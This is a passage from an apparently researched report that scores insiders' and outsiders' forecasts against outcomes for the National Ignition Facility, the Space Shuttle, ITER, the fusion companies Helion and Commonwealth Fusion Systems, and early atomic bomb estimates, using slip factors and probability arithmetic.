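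Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) crushes its fuel, whereas ITER will confine its fuel with magnets. NIF fires 192 laser beams into a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, heating the inside of the cylinder so that it gives off X-rays. The X-rays heat a peppercorn-sized capsule of frozen fuel in the middle. The outside of the capsule's shell blows off like rocket exhaust and drives the rest inwards. The designers planned for 1.8 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy. A one-kilowatt heater uses that much in half an hour, but the laser delivers it in billionths of a second.

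NIF took 12 years to build and cost $3.5 billion. At the dedication on 29 May 2009, Livermore's director, George Miller, said, "I think we'll get ignition relatively shortly after we turn the facility on," according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*.

Livermore had also given more specific dates than "relatively shortly". It planned its first attempt for 2010 and aimed to reach fusion in 2011, according to Pleasanton Weekly's *World class laser facility to be dedicated at Livermore Lab today* (2009). The official ignition campaign had until 30 September 2012, a year longer than its managers had first planned. Science News reports that NIF officials were confident they would meet this deadline. This report scores Livermore's forecast against the 2012 deadline because it is the most favorable of these dates to Livermore.

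### Three reasons for confidence

*The Development of Indirect Drive ICF and the Countdown to Ignition Experiments* (2007), a talk to plasma physicists by John Lindl, the chief scientist of Livermore's laser programme, gave three reasons to believe that ignition would work. Scientists had been experimenting on smaller lasers for over three decades. They had checked their simulation codes against the results. Weapons scientists had also tested the basic idea with nuclear explosions in a classified programme called Halite/Centurion, with excellent results.

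Livermore had data from earlier lasers, which had much less energy than NIF, and from nuclear explosives, which had much more. Having evidence from both sides may have made the forecast look safer than it was. A nuclear explosion can't show how laser light will behave inside a gold cylinder, so for that part of the problem the scientists had only the smaller lasers and simulation codes.

In one exercise, they used the codes to simulate the planned capsule 10,000 times in one dimension, treating it as a perfect sphere and randomly varying 34 features, such as the thickness of its layers and the timing of the shock waves. The capsule released over 2 MJ in 95% of the runs. They also ran 360 two-dimensional simulations with rough surfaces, and about 85% of those released over 1 MJ, which Lindl counted as ignition.

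The simulations showed how well the design could cope with small flaws in the capsule or the laser pulse. But they all relied on the same physics, so 85% was at best the chance of ignition if the physics in the code was right. An outsider would have needed a longer calculation:

chance of ignition = chance the code is right × 0.85 + chance it is wrong × chance of ignition anyway

Suppose the outsider gives the code a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the capsule has a 10% chance of igniting if the code is wrong. The chance of ignition is then 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 48%. Running another 10,000 simulations would make the code's 85% estimate more precise without giving the outsider any more reason to trust the code.

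Lindl knew the codes might be inaccurate. He said the key question was whether the uncertainties would be acceptable after a programme of tuning, not how well the codes could predict an ignition shot in advance. Livermore planned 100 to 200 shots to adjust the laser and the capsule before it first tried for ignition. The plan was sensible, but tuning works only if at least one of the available settings gives the right result.

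He was also more cautious than his director, concluding that the design had "a credible chance" of igniting early on but that success would probably take a few years. This was later than "relatively shortly" but fairly close to September 2012, so there is little sign that Livermore's scientists privately expected ignition much later.

Livermore had one discouraging precedent. According to Science News, it built an earlier laser, Nova, in 1984 to achieve ignition, and many simulations predicted success, but Nova never came close. One failure is too few to estimate how often such forecasts fail, but the Nova forecast was of much the same kind as the later one.

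### What happened to the capsules

The ignition campaign began in the autumn of 2010. By the summer of 2012, the laser was working very well, but the capsules weren't igniting. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) summarised a review panel's opinions for the US Department of Energy. The best simulation codes had predicted that the existing designs would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. The reviewers thought the gap between the codes and the experiments was the most important problem to solve.

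Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule inside the gold cylinder than the scientists had expected. Modellers had to correct the simulated X-ray drive by up to 60% to match how the capsules moved, and the correction varied during the shot. Better data on the shell material had recently cut the correction to about 20%, but nobody had fully explained the rest.

The shell also burned away somewhat differently than predicted, and the capsule imploded more slowly than the 370 km/s Livermore wanted. When the scientists drove capsules faster than about 300 km/s, shell material mixed into the fuel and the yield fell sharply, which the reviewers called a "mix cliff". Cold shell material in the hot centre stops the fuel from heating up enough to ignite.

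The scientists could avoid spoiling the fuel by driving the capsule more gently, but then it had too little energy. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so fuel moving at 300 km/s has only (300/370)², or about 66%, of the energy it would have at 370 km/s. A thicker shell might have resisted mixing, but it needed a more powerful laser pulse. Livermore's designers had assumed they could burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing mattered, but it began to matter with 0.40 milligrams left.

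The compressed fuel reached 85% of the density measure needed for ignition, but only a third to a half of the pressure needed. The campaign's overall measure of progress combined the yield with how tightly the fuel was compressed, and a score of 1.0 meant 1 MJ of fusion energy in neutrons. A capsule that heated itself significantly would score 0.3 to 0.5, but the score in July 2012 was 0.1.

The score had risen quickly at first. Hand (2012), in *Laser fusion nears crucial milestone*, reported that NIF had reached 1% of the conditions for ignition when the campaign began and 10% by March 2012. It had already reached 10% by November 2011. Anyone who extended the early trend, a tenfold gain in a little over a year, would have expected ignition around the end of 2012. But the score was still 10% in July 2012.

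In March, with less than seven months of the fiscal year left, NIF's director, Ed Moses, still told Hand that "we have all the capability to make it happen in fiscal year 2012". Livermore was already planning a pilot power plant, and the project's head thought it could supply the grid by the early 2020s. If Moses's statement counts as a forecast of ignition by September, its slip factor is about 19. His date was the same as the one from 2009, though there was now much more evidence against it.

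### Outside the tested range

Livermore couldn't have learned everything that would go wrong from earlier experiments. GAO noted that when its scientists studied capsule instability on other lasers, they worked at lower speeds and pressures than they expected at NIF. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the ignition effort at the Department of Energy, told Science News, "Everyone knew this was an extrapolation beyond what we believed we could extrapolate to." He added that it was the best they could do at the time.

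Suppose scientists test capsules at speeds up to 250 km/s and find that the yield rises smoothly with speed. A simulation can match every result and still miss a sharp drop in yield at 300 km/s, because none of the tests went that fast. If they run another hundred tests at 250 km/s, they will probably trust the simulation more, even though those tests can't show whether the yield drops at 300 km/s.

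Implosions are especially hard to extrapolate because tiny bumps on the capsule grow exponentially. A bump that grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) seven times ends up about 1,100 times its original size, and an eighth time brings it to about 3,000. A scientist who expected seven rather than eight could therefore be badly wrong about whether the capsule would survive.

Correcting the codes to fit NIF's own shots didn't solve the problem either. In November 2011 Steven Koonin, then the department's undersecretary for science, reported that the best shots produced only 20% of the predicted yield even after ad hoc corrections, according to *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (Physics Today, 2011). A correction can make up for missing physics in the shots it was fitted to, but it may not work for a new design.

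### Outsiders with the same data

In 2005 the US government asked JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises it, to assess the plan for ignition in 2010. JASON's members spent three days at Livermore, heard detailed briefings and corresponded extensively with NIF's staff. Like METR's researchers at Anthropic, they were outsiders with private information, and they saw enough of the same evidence as Livermore that the two forecasts can be compared.

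Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues concluded in *NIF Ignition* (2005) that success in the early attempts in 2010, "while possible, is unlikely". They noted that Livermore had studied how flaws in a capsule would affect its yield, but not how errors in the simulation codes would affect the predictions. They also found little ability to predict how the laser would interact with the hot gas in the cylinder. When Livermore fired some of NIF's first beams at test targets in 2004, as much as 25% of the light bounced back. Simulations explained the amount afterwards, but nobody had been able to predict it.

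The panel thought Livermore had planned its measuring instruments largely on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. It wanted more instruments that could show why a capsule had failed, since many faults would produce the same low yield. The students who forecast their own work similarly overlooked what might go wrong.

JASON was right to doubt that ignition would happen in 2010, but partly for the wrong reasons. It considered the plan to start with only 1 MJ of laser energy one of the biggest risks. By 2012 the laser had exceeded 1.8 MJ, and the capsules still didn't ignite. JASON's worries about uneven implosions and unstable capsules were more accurate. The panel gave no date for success and said the time required was extremely difficult to predict, which in hindsight was one of its best judgements.

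In a 2009 follow-up, JASON praised Livermore's progress but still thought ignition in 2010 unlikely. Livermore had taken four years to set up the standing committee of outside experts that the panel had recommended. The committee reported to Livermore's own director, and GAO doubted its members could be fully candid.

The reviewers whose opinions Crandall summarised met in May 2012, with seven months of the year left. They had far more data than JASON, including results from the ignition shots, and were right again when they judged ignition that year "highly unlikely". The department had asked each of them for a probability, but Crandall reported their answers only in words, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from the summary.

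Several of the same reviewers were optimistic that NIF would achieve ignition within a few years, but it took ten and a half. If "a few years" meant three to five, their slip factor was between 2.1 and 3.5, which is better than Livermore's but still poor. Others wondered whether NIF had enough energy to ignite a capsule.

Their independence and inside data helped them much more in forecasting the next seven months than the next decade. They could forecast the rest of 2012 just by seeing that the score was a tenth of what it should be and that nobody knew how to raise it quickly. But to forecast the year of ignition, they had to guess which remedy would work and how long it would take to find, and they couldn't learn that from the failed shots. Five of the ten also weren't very independent, since they came from Livermore or its partner institutions in the campaign.

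Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, forecasts that ignition won't happen within a year are easy to get right. Someone who predicted every January from 2010 that ignition wouldn't happen that year would have been right 12 times before being wrong in 2022. JASON and the 2012 reviewers deserve credit for giving specific technical reasons, but two correct short-range forecasts don't show that either group could have predicted when ignition would happen.

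In 2012, Moses was more hopeful about the same results. After the deadline had passed, he said that ignition quality had improved about a hundredfold and that NIF only had to double the pressure for the fuel to heat itself and burn. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) also quotes him as saying that science isn't normally delivered on a schedule. The reviewers gave similar figures for the pressure and disagreed with him mainly about how hard the last doubling would be.

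### The critic who expected failure

Stephen Bodner, who used to run the laser fusion programme at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had doubted NIF since before construction began. In a 1995 paper he predicted that the laser would make the hot gas in the cylinder unstable, and that this and unpredictable magnetic fields would prevent the even implosions needed for ignition. He was also a consultant to the JASON panel in 2005. When Livermore finished the laser in 2009, he was still predicting failure, according to Kramer (2009), in *LLNL’s laser fusion facility complete, but will it work?*

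In May 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore for the Department of Energy, seemed to concede much of Bodner's case. Its reviewers wrote that the question was now whether NIF could ignite in its current form, rather than when. They knew of no design that would guarantee ignition, and they blamed the failure on poor management and on codes that didn't capture the necessary physics. Bodner told the American Institute of Physics that the review had vindicated him (*National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits*, 2016).

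NIF ignited six and a half years later, still using a glass laser and a metal cylinder. Bodner had predicted what would happen by 2012 much better than Livermore had, but he was wrong that the approach wouldn't work. He also had interests of his own, since he favoured a different kind of laser and had helped to build two of them. The 2016 reviewers said only that they didn't know whether NIF would ignite, which was reasonable given the errors in the codes' predictions.

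### Ignition and after

On 8 August 2021, a NIF shot released more than 1.3 MJ, eight times the yield of shots that spring and 25 times the 2018 record (Hall, 2021, *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition*). NIF passed the campaign's test in December 2022, when the fuel released 3.15 MJ (Gizmodo, *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough*) from roughly 2.1 MJ of laser energy (Longenecker, 2025, *New Laser Fusion Experiment Doubles Energy Output of Prior Breakthrough*). The fuel therefore produced about 1.5 times the energy that the laser delivered, though the laser uses far more electricity than it delivers as laser energy.

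From the dedication in May 2009, Livermore had about 3.3 years until its deadline, and it took about 13.5 years:

slip factor = 13.5 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 4

If Livermore's goal was the end of 2011, the slip factor is about 5. If ignition meant a yield of 1 MJ, as it did in Lindl's talk, NIF achieved it in August 2021 and the slip factor is about 3.7.

The yield jumped because of the feedback that makes ignition possible. As a rough illustration, suppose that each unit of fusion energy heats the fuel enough to release another *f* units. The total yield is then 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times what the fuel would have released without this feedback. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this multiplier from 2 to 2.5, but raising *f* from 0.85 to 0.95 increases it from about 6.7 to 20. Years of improvement may therefore barely show in the yield before a small gain multiplies it. Even in early 2021, insiders who looked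 only at yields would have had trouble seeing how close they were to ignition.

By 2022 the laser was delivering more energy than its designers had planned, and Livermore had replaced the plastic shells with dense carbon, essentially diamond. Lindl had mentioned diamond in 2007 as a third option, after beryllium and plastic. He noted that its surface was very smooth and that it absorbed energy so well that using it was equivalent to having 10% to 20% more laser energy. Livermore's insiders therefore had part of the answer 15 years early, but only as one of several options, and they couldn't reliably predict with their codes which would work.

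NIF's yields have since risen to 5.2 MJ in February 2024 and a record 8.6 MJ in April 2025, the latter from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). The record shot repeated a design that had yielded only 5 MJ in February 2025, and the laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. So even with working capsules, insiders can't forecast the yield of a particular shot very closely.

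The new capsules contain tungsten, which shields the fuel from early heating. Livermore used to put the tungsten in a layer with sharp edges, but simulations showed that these edges could make the shell unstable. The amount of tungsten now changes gradually through the shell, and the yield was up to 2.2 times that of the nearest comparable shot, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). The simulation codes are evidently useful for improving a design that already works, even though they failed to predict whether the original design would work. As of November 2026, the record yield was still 8.6 MJ.

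Livermore's original forecast of the yield has proved even less accurate than its forecast of the date. In 2007 Lindl calculated that the planned capsule would yield about 20 MJ from 1.3 MJ of laser energy, or 15 times the energy put in. The best shot so far has yielded about four times the energy put in.

NIF's current director now expects yields above 30 MJ after an upgrade that should begin operating in 2032 if it is funded (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). Damage to the optics has forced Livermore to limit the laser to 1.9 MJ for now. The upgrade would raise its maximum energy by 18%, from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ, but the yield would have to more than triple from the present record. Livermore can now check its codes against capsules that ignited, which it couldn't do in 2009, but it would again be relying on those codes well outside the range it has tested.

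## Space Shuttle and fusion reactor schedules that had to win approval

Livermore's scientists seem to have believed the date they gave for laser fusion. It is harder to tell what the people behind the Space Shuttle and ITER believed, because they gave their estimates to governments that could have refused to fund the projects. But both projects lasted long enough for outsiders to compare estimates from before and after approval. If insiders were optimistic only to win approval, their estimates should have become more realistic once they had it.

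### A spacecraft that had to fly every week

NASA wanted the Shuttle to replace most of the rockets that America used once and threw away. A reusable spacecraft costs a great deal to develop and keep ready even if it hardly flies, so the cost per flight depends on how often it does:

cost per flight = cost of one extra flight + fixed costs ÷ number of flights

Forecasters could make the Shuttle look cheap by assuming enough flights. In mid-1970, Max Hunter of Lockheed proposed that 95 flights a year would cut the cost to about $350,000 per flight, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

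In May 1971 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to cap NASA's spending for five years, which left less for the Shuttle than NASA wanted. George Low, NASA's deputy head, responded with a plan that kept Shuttle spending to $1 billion a year, enough to pay for the orbiter but not the booster meant to launch it. The National Space Society quotes him as later calling this approach "the only one which could convince the OMB". NASA gave up its fully reusable design and chose a cheaper one with a disposable fuel tank.

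To show that the Shuttle was worth building, NASA hired Mathematica, a Princeton firm headed by the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Conclusions of an Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, which the firm finished in January 1972, was based on 514 flights between 1979 and 1990, or about 43 a year. Launches made up about a tenth of the cost of a typical satellite programme, so Mathematica also counted savings on the satellites, which astronauts could repair or bring home.

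A simplified calculation shows how much the cost per flight depended on flying 514 times. NASA planned to develop the Shuttle for about $5.5 billion, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*. Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy researcher who studied the programme's costs, said in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) that NASA then promised a marginal cost of about $15 million a flight. Spread over 514 flights, development adds $10.7 million to each, for a total of about $26 million. The Shuttle actually flew about 4.5 times a year. At that rate it would have made 54 flights in those 12 years, and development would have added $102 million to each, for a total of $117 million.

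The Shuttle also had to cost less to use than the rockets it replaced. *The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* (2011), a blog post, quotes a break-even point of around 25 flights a year for the type of Shuttle that NASA chose. Over 12 years that is 300 flights, so each flight would have to save about $18 million, ignoring interest, to repay the $5.5 billion. At that saving per flight, the government would be about $3.9 billion better off after 514 flights and about $4.5 billion worse off after 54.

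Mathematica's economists based the number of flights on NASA and Defense Department projections of how much they would launch, and NASA needed a high number to justify the Shuttle. The study could therefore be competent and still mislead, because it showed only that the Shuttle would pay for itself if it flew that often. NASA made a less conditional case in public, telling Congress that the Shuttle would put payloads into orbit for much less than any other launch vehicle, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011).

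### What the Shuttle did

President Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972, and NASA expected to develop it in six years. It first flew in April 1981, a little over nine years after approval. The slip factor was about 1.5, which is respectable for a new kind of spacecraft.

The forecast of 514 flights in 12 years was much further off. The Shuttle made 135 flights in 30 years, and at that rate 514 flights would have taken about 114 years, about 9.5 times as long as forecast. Scoring only the date of the first flight would miss most of what went wrong, because the economic case depended on the flight rate.

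*Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) published figures that Pielke and Radford Byerly compiled for the whole programme. According to SpaceNews, they came to more than $192 billion from 1971 to 2010, or about $1.5 billion a flight, in 2010 dollars. That is 100 times the $15 million that NASA promised, but the ratio overstates the overrun because American prices rose roughly four- to fivefold in between, and the $15 million covered only the cost of one extra flight, while the $1.5 billion includes a share of all programme costs. Leaving out development lowers the average only a little, to $1.2 billion for the operational years from 1982 to 2010, according to *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*.

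Much of the money went to things NASA needed no matter how often the shuttle flew, including a workforce of 35,000 people. About 20 years earlier, Pielke and Byerly had predicted eight flights a year at an annual cost of about $6.2 billion, but NASA averaged 4.7 a year at about $4.7 billion. It flew 41% less than they predicted but spent only 24% less, so each flight cost about $1 billion instead of $775 million.

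Pielke and Byerly weren't trying to sell a spacecraft and had eight years of flight records, yet they overestimated the flight rate by 70%. But they gave a range for the cost per flight, and Pielke reports that the actual cost fell in the middle of it. NASA's planners had no flight records in 1972, so they couldn't have used the same method, but they could have given a range of flight rates. If that range had included ten flights a year, Congress would have seen that the Shuttle might never pay for itself.

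*The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* calls the economic case "a pack of lies" and claims that people knew the flight rate was impossible. Proving that would take internal documents from the time. NASA's behavior after approval doesn't settle the question. When GAO reviewed NASA's cost estimates in 1973, NASA was using a plan with 581 flights, even more than Mathematica had assumed. If NASA had chosen the earlier number only to win approval, it might have quietly lowered it afterward. But NASA still had to justify the Shuttle, because GAO was questioning the economic case and Congress voted on the funding every year.

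### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

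NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing at least two in 135 flights was about 39% if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

That comparison slightly favors the engineers, since they gave Feynman their estimates after Challenger. It is fairer to count only the 110 flights that came afterwards. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least one of them was 67%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about 1 in 900. NASA had also redesigned the boosters by then, so the risk had probably fallen, but the managers' estimate still looks far too low.

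Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the estimate, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers. An outsider who heard only "NASA's estimate" couldn't have known that people within the agency disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

Engineers also disagreed with each other, so the errors can't simply be blamed on managers. Feynman reported that engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's main engines, estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they worked for the company that sold them.

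The most useful estimate came from a range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100. Anybody could have taken this outside view without private data. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a spacecraft with a crew must have a probability of success very close to 1. They were treating what NASA required of the Shuttle as evidence of how it would perform.

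### ITER's four schedules

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot fusion fuel in place with magnets. The European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea are building it in southern France under an agreement signed in 2006. The project has had four official schedules. Its director general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced the latest in 2024. Under that schedule, experiments will start in 2034, about 18 years later than first planned, and the latest delay adds about €5 billion to the cost, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026).

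The table below gives times in whole years. The costs are approximate because the members make most of the parts themselves and nobody has a complete record of what they spent. "First plasma" means the first time the machine produces the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion would occur.

| Schedule | First plasma | Approximate cost | Slip factor by late 2026 | Slip factor if ITER starts in 2034 |
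|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 agreement | 2016 | €5 billion | At least 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2010 baseline | 2019 | €15 billion | At least 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2016 baseline | 2025 | €20 billion | At least 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | €5 billion more | Not yet due | 1.0 |
| Status in late 2026 | 2034 | No new total | Not yet due | 1.0 |

The fusion reactor's first plasma was officially expected in ten years as of 2006, nine as of 2010, nine as of 2016 and still ten as of 2024. The cost also grew to at least four times the original figure, an overrun of at least 300%, compared with an average of 28% for the 258 transport projects.

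The latest delay is somewhat less serious than it looks because the milestone has changed. Under the 2016 schedule, first plasma was to be a brief test of an incomplete machine. The 2024 schedule starts later but with more of the machine in place. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) reports that the date for full magnetic energy, with the magnets working at full strength, moved only from 2033 to 2036. Measured from 2016, that is a slip factor of about 1.2 instead of 2.0.

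### Why ITER was late

The members approved ITER before its engineers had finished the design. They also agreed to contribute mostly parts rather than money, so that each country's industry would gain experience. This arrangement helped win approval but made the machine harder to build. South Korea made four of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, and Europe made the other five. According to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026), Europe's share took 16 years, while the 2006 schedule had allowed ten for the entire machine.

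A late delivery from any one of ITER's seven members could hold up the whole machine. ITER's managers had much less power than a company running such a project would have had to move an order from a slow factory to a faster one, because the factories answered to the members.

Some parts also arrived with faults. In late 2021, leak tests found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the very cold magnets. Sözcü attributes the cracks to mechanical stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left by silver plating. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out a module already in place.

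Outside reviewers had warned about ITER's schedule. In 2013 William Madia, a former director of American national laboratories, led a management review for the ITER council. It recommended a faster change of director general, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule. A second group found that first plasma in 2025 was achievable, but only as the earliest technically possible date, with no allowance for contingency.

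ITER's estimates improved only slowly after approval. The dates given in 2010 and 2016, after the members had committed themselves, will have slip factors of 2.7 and 2.0 if the machine starts in 2034. The wish to win approval in 2006 can't explain those later errors, but ITER's insiders, like the Shuttle's, always risked something by being candid. Every new schedule came with a request for more money, and an honest date might have led a member to leave.

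The 2024 schedule has started better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that ITER had installed the sixth of nine vessel modules almost six months ahead of schedule. Europe's last sector reached the site in October, and the seventh module went in on 25 and 26 November with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two are due by the middle of 2027. Techniques de l'Ingénieur had given the end of 2026 as the goal for all nine, so whether the work is ahead depends somewhat on the schedule used. ITER's staff can now learn from several installed modules, which should make their forecasts for the remaining ones fairly good. That experience helps less with forecasting the later work, which they haven't done before.

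### Dates that depended on money

Fusion researchers can fairly defend some early dates on the grounds that they depended on money that never came. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion with five levels of funding. The highest was expected to produce a demonstration power plant in 1990, and the next three in 1993, 1998 and 2005. The lowest, with roughly level spending, had no date because it was never expected to produce a plant. Congress later let spending fall below even that level.

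The government never paid for the programme that was supposed to deliver a plant by 2005, so it would be unfair to say that the researchers promised one in 29 years and still hadn't built it after 50, a slip factor of at least 1.7. If anything, the plan's lowest curve has held up well.

But the missing money also means that the more optimistic curves can't be tested. Nobody knows whether full funding would have produced a plant in 1990, in 2010 or not at all. The planners were asking for money, so they had some reason to make the expensive options look fast.

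Projects that did get their funding suggest how far to trust such curves. Livermore got its laser but missed its ignition date by ten years. ITER's members paid far more than they had agreed to in 2006, and a larger budget would not have fixed its cracked pipes. Pielke and Byerly found that the Shuttle was slightly over budget and "severely short in capability". More money might well have sped up each of these projects, but the amount insiders originally requested wasn't enough.

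The budget office forced NASA to accept a worse Shuttle, which may explain why the Shuttle cost so much to fly. But the budget cap is a weak excuse for the promise of frequent flights, because NASA was making that promise about the Shuttle it could afford. Mathematica finished its study after the cap, when it already favoured a cheaper, partly reusable design. NASA has a better excuse for the space tug, a vehicle meant to carry satellites from the Shuttle to higher orbits, because the economic case depended on the tug and the government never built it.

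An outsider given a conditional date needs to know how likely the condition is. Suppose a legislature has a 20% chance of fully funding a programme, and a fully funded programme has a 40% chance of meeting its date. If the programme can't meet the date without full funding, its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The 1976 plan gave a date for each level of funding, but not the probability of receiving that funding or of meeting the date with it. The planners dealt with Congress every year and must have had some idea which funding level was most likely, and the plan would have been a forecast if they had included that judgement.

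### Private fusion companies

Investors have since supplied some of the money that governments didn't. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company, has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30% of the fusion industry's capital. That implies a total of around $13 billion. These companies also give their funders dates, which are earlier than ITER's.

Helion Energy has given the earliest target dates for fusion power. When it raised $500 million in 2021, it expected that as soon as 2024 its Polaris prototype would generate more electricity than it used. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from a power plant that would come online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a year, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*.

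Polaris began operating in late 2024. POWER Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* reports that in January 2026 Polaris reached 150 million degrees Celsius, a record for a private company. Helion says that its commercial plants need 250 to 300 million. As of April 2026, no fusion machine had produced more electricity than it consumed, so the slip factor for Helion's net electricity date was already at least 1.4. However, because Helion had written "as soon as" 2024, which made that year the earliest date, it can say that it never promised 2024.

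Helion has since weakened both goals. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company's website no longer predicted that the Microsoft plant, Orion, would start producing electricity by 2028, and instead gave that year for "initial operations", which it didn't define. Helion has also changed the goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", saying the older term was poorly defined and confusing. A machine that used 100 units of electricity and got back 90, one of them from fusion, would meet the new goal but not the old one.

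Helion executive Jackie Siebens said in the summer of 2026 that the plant would "in no universe" be running at its full 50 megawatts in 2028. This was consistent with the 2023 announcement, which allowed a year to reach full power, so a plant that came online in late 2028 would get there in late 2029. More importantly, Helion may no longer be promising to deliver any electricity in 2028.

Helion must pay Microsoft penalties if it misses the deadline, its chief executive, David Kirtley, told The Spokesman-Review in *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* He said the company was on track for 2028 but added, "I worry about it." The penalties are some evidence that Helion believes its date, but the companies haven't disclosed their size. Siebens said that the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. If a plant can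 meet those terms without supplying power, Helion could avoid the penalties and still miss the goal most people remember, which is to supply power by 2028.

The early dates have meanwhile been valuable to Helion. The company raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). It added $35 million in September, a week after Neuhauser's article (Stiffler 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

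In papers published in 2026, two physicists questioned whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's design assumes that the fuel's ions will stay much hotter than its electrons, but Karl Lackner argued that they probably wouldn't in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the ions cool, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest. The company's private results might settle the argument, but Neuhauser notes that it generally shares much less about its research than its competitors do.

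Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) has published more. It is building a tokamak called SPARC, which is much smaller than ITER but has stronger magnets, and its scientists published seven papers on the physics in 2020. In June 2026, CFS and its partners published five more about ARC, the power plant that will follow. The company says these five papers make it more confident in a route to putting electricity on the grid in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Outsiders can check the physics in the papers against decades of results from other tokamaks. The papers are much weaker evidence about dates, because a machine that works as designed can still be finished years late.

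SPARC is already behind its first schedule. In 2021, when CFS raised $1.8 billion, it aimed to have the machine running in 2025. In early 2026, CFS's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said SPARC was about 70% complete and "We're going to turn it on in 2027" (Los Angeles Times, *The ‘Power Move’*, 2026). In July, the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put it at about 80% and said he had no update on the completion date (POWER Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). In October, the company was still aiming for 2027 (Cadena 3, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*).

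If CFS kept gaining ten percentage points every six or seven months, it would finish SPARC in the second half of 2027. That makes its current date plausible, with little time to spare. But the last 20% of building a machine includes connecting and testing systems that have never worked together, and it may well take longer than the 20% before it. After turning SPARC on, CFS still has to get more energy out of the fuel than it puts in, and then build a plant that sells electricity. Its insiders can count the parts still missing from SPARC, so outsiders should give their 2027 date much more weight than their date for supplying power to the grid.

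## Schedules for the atomic and hydrogen bombs before and after a workable design

The builders of the atomic bomb started out as unsure of what it would require as people are today about a working fusion power plant. Four years later, they were counting kilograms of material, and their forecasts were off by only days. They recorded many of these forecasts in secret documents, so we can see how their accuracy changed.

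An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. In 1941 nobody had a useful quantity of either. Forecasters had to guess how much a bomb would need, whether factories could produce it and whether the bomb would explode.

### Estimates from 1941 to 1945

Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists investigating uranium weapons for the government, gave one of the first serious dates for an atomic bomb. Its members wrote that they had started "with more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 they were convinced that a bomb was practicable. The chemical company ICI estimated that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. The United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, which gives the estimate a slip factor of about 1.65.

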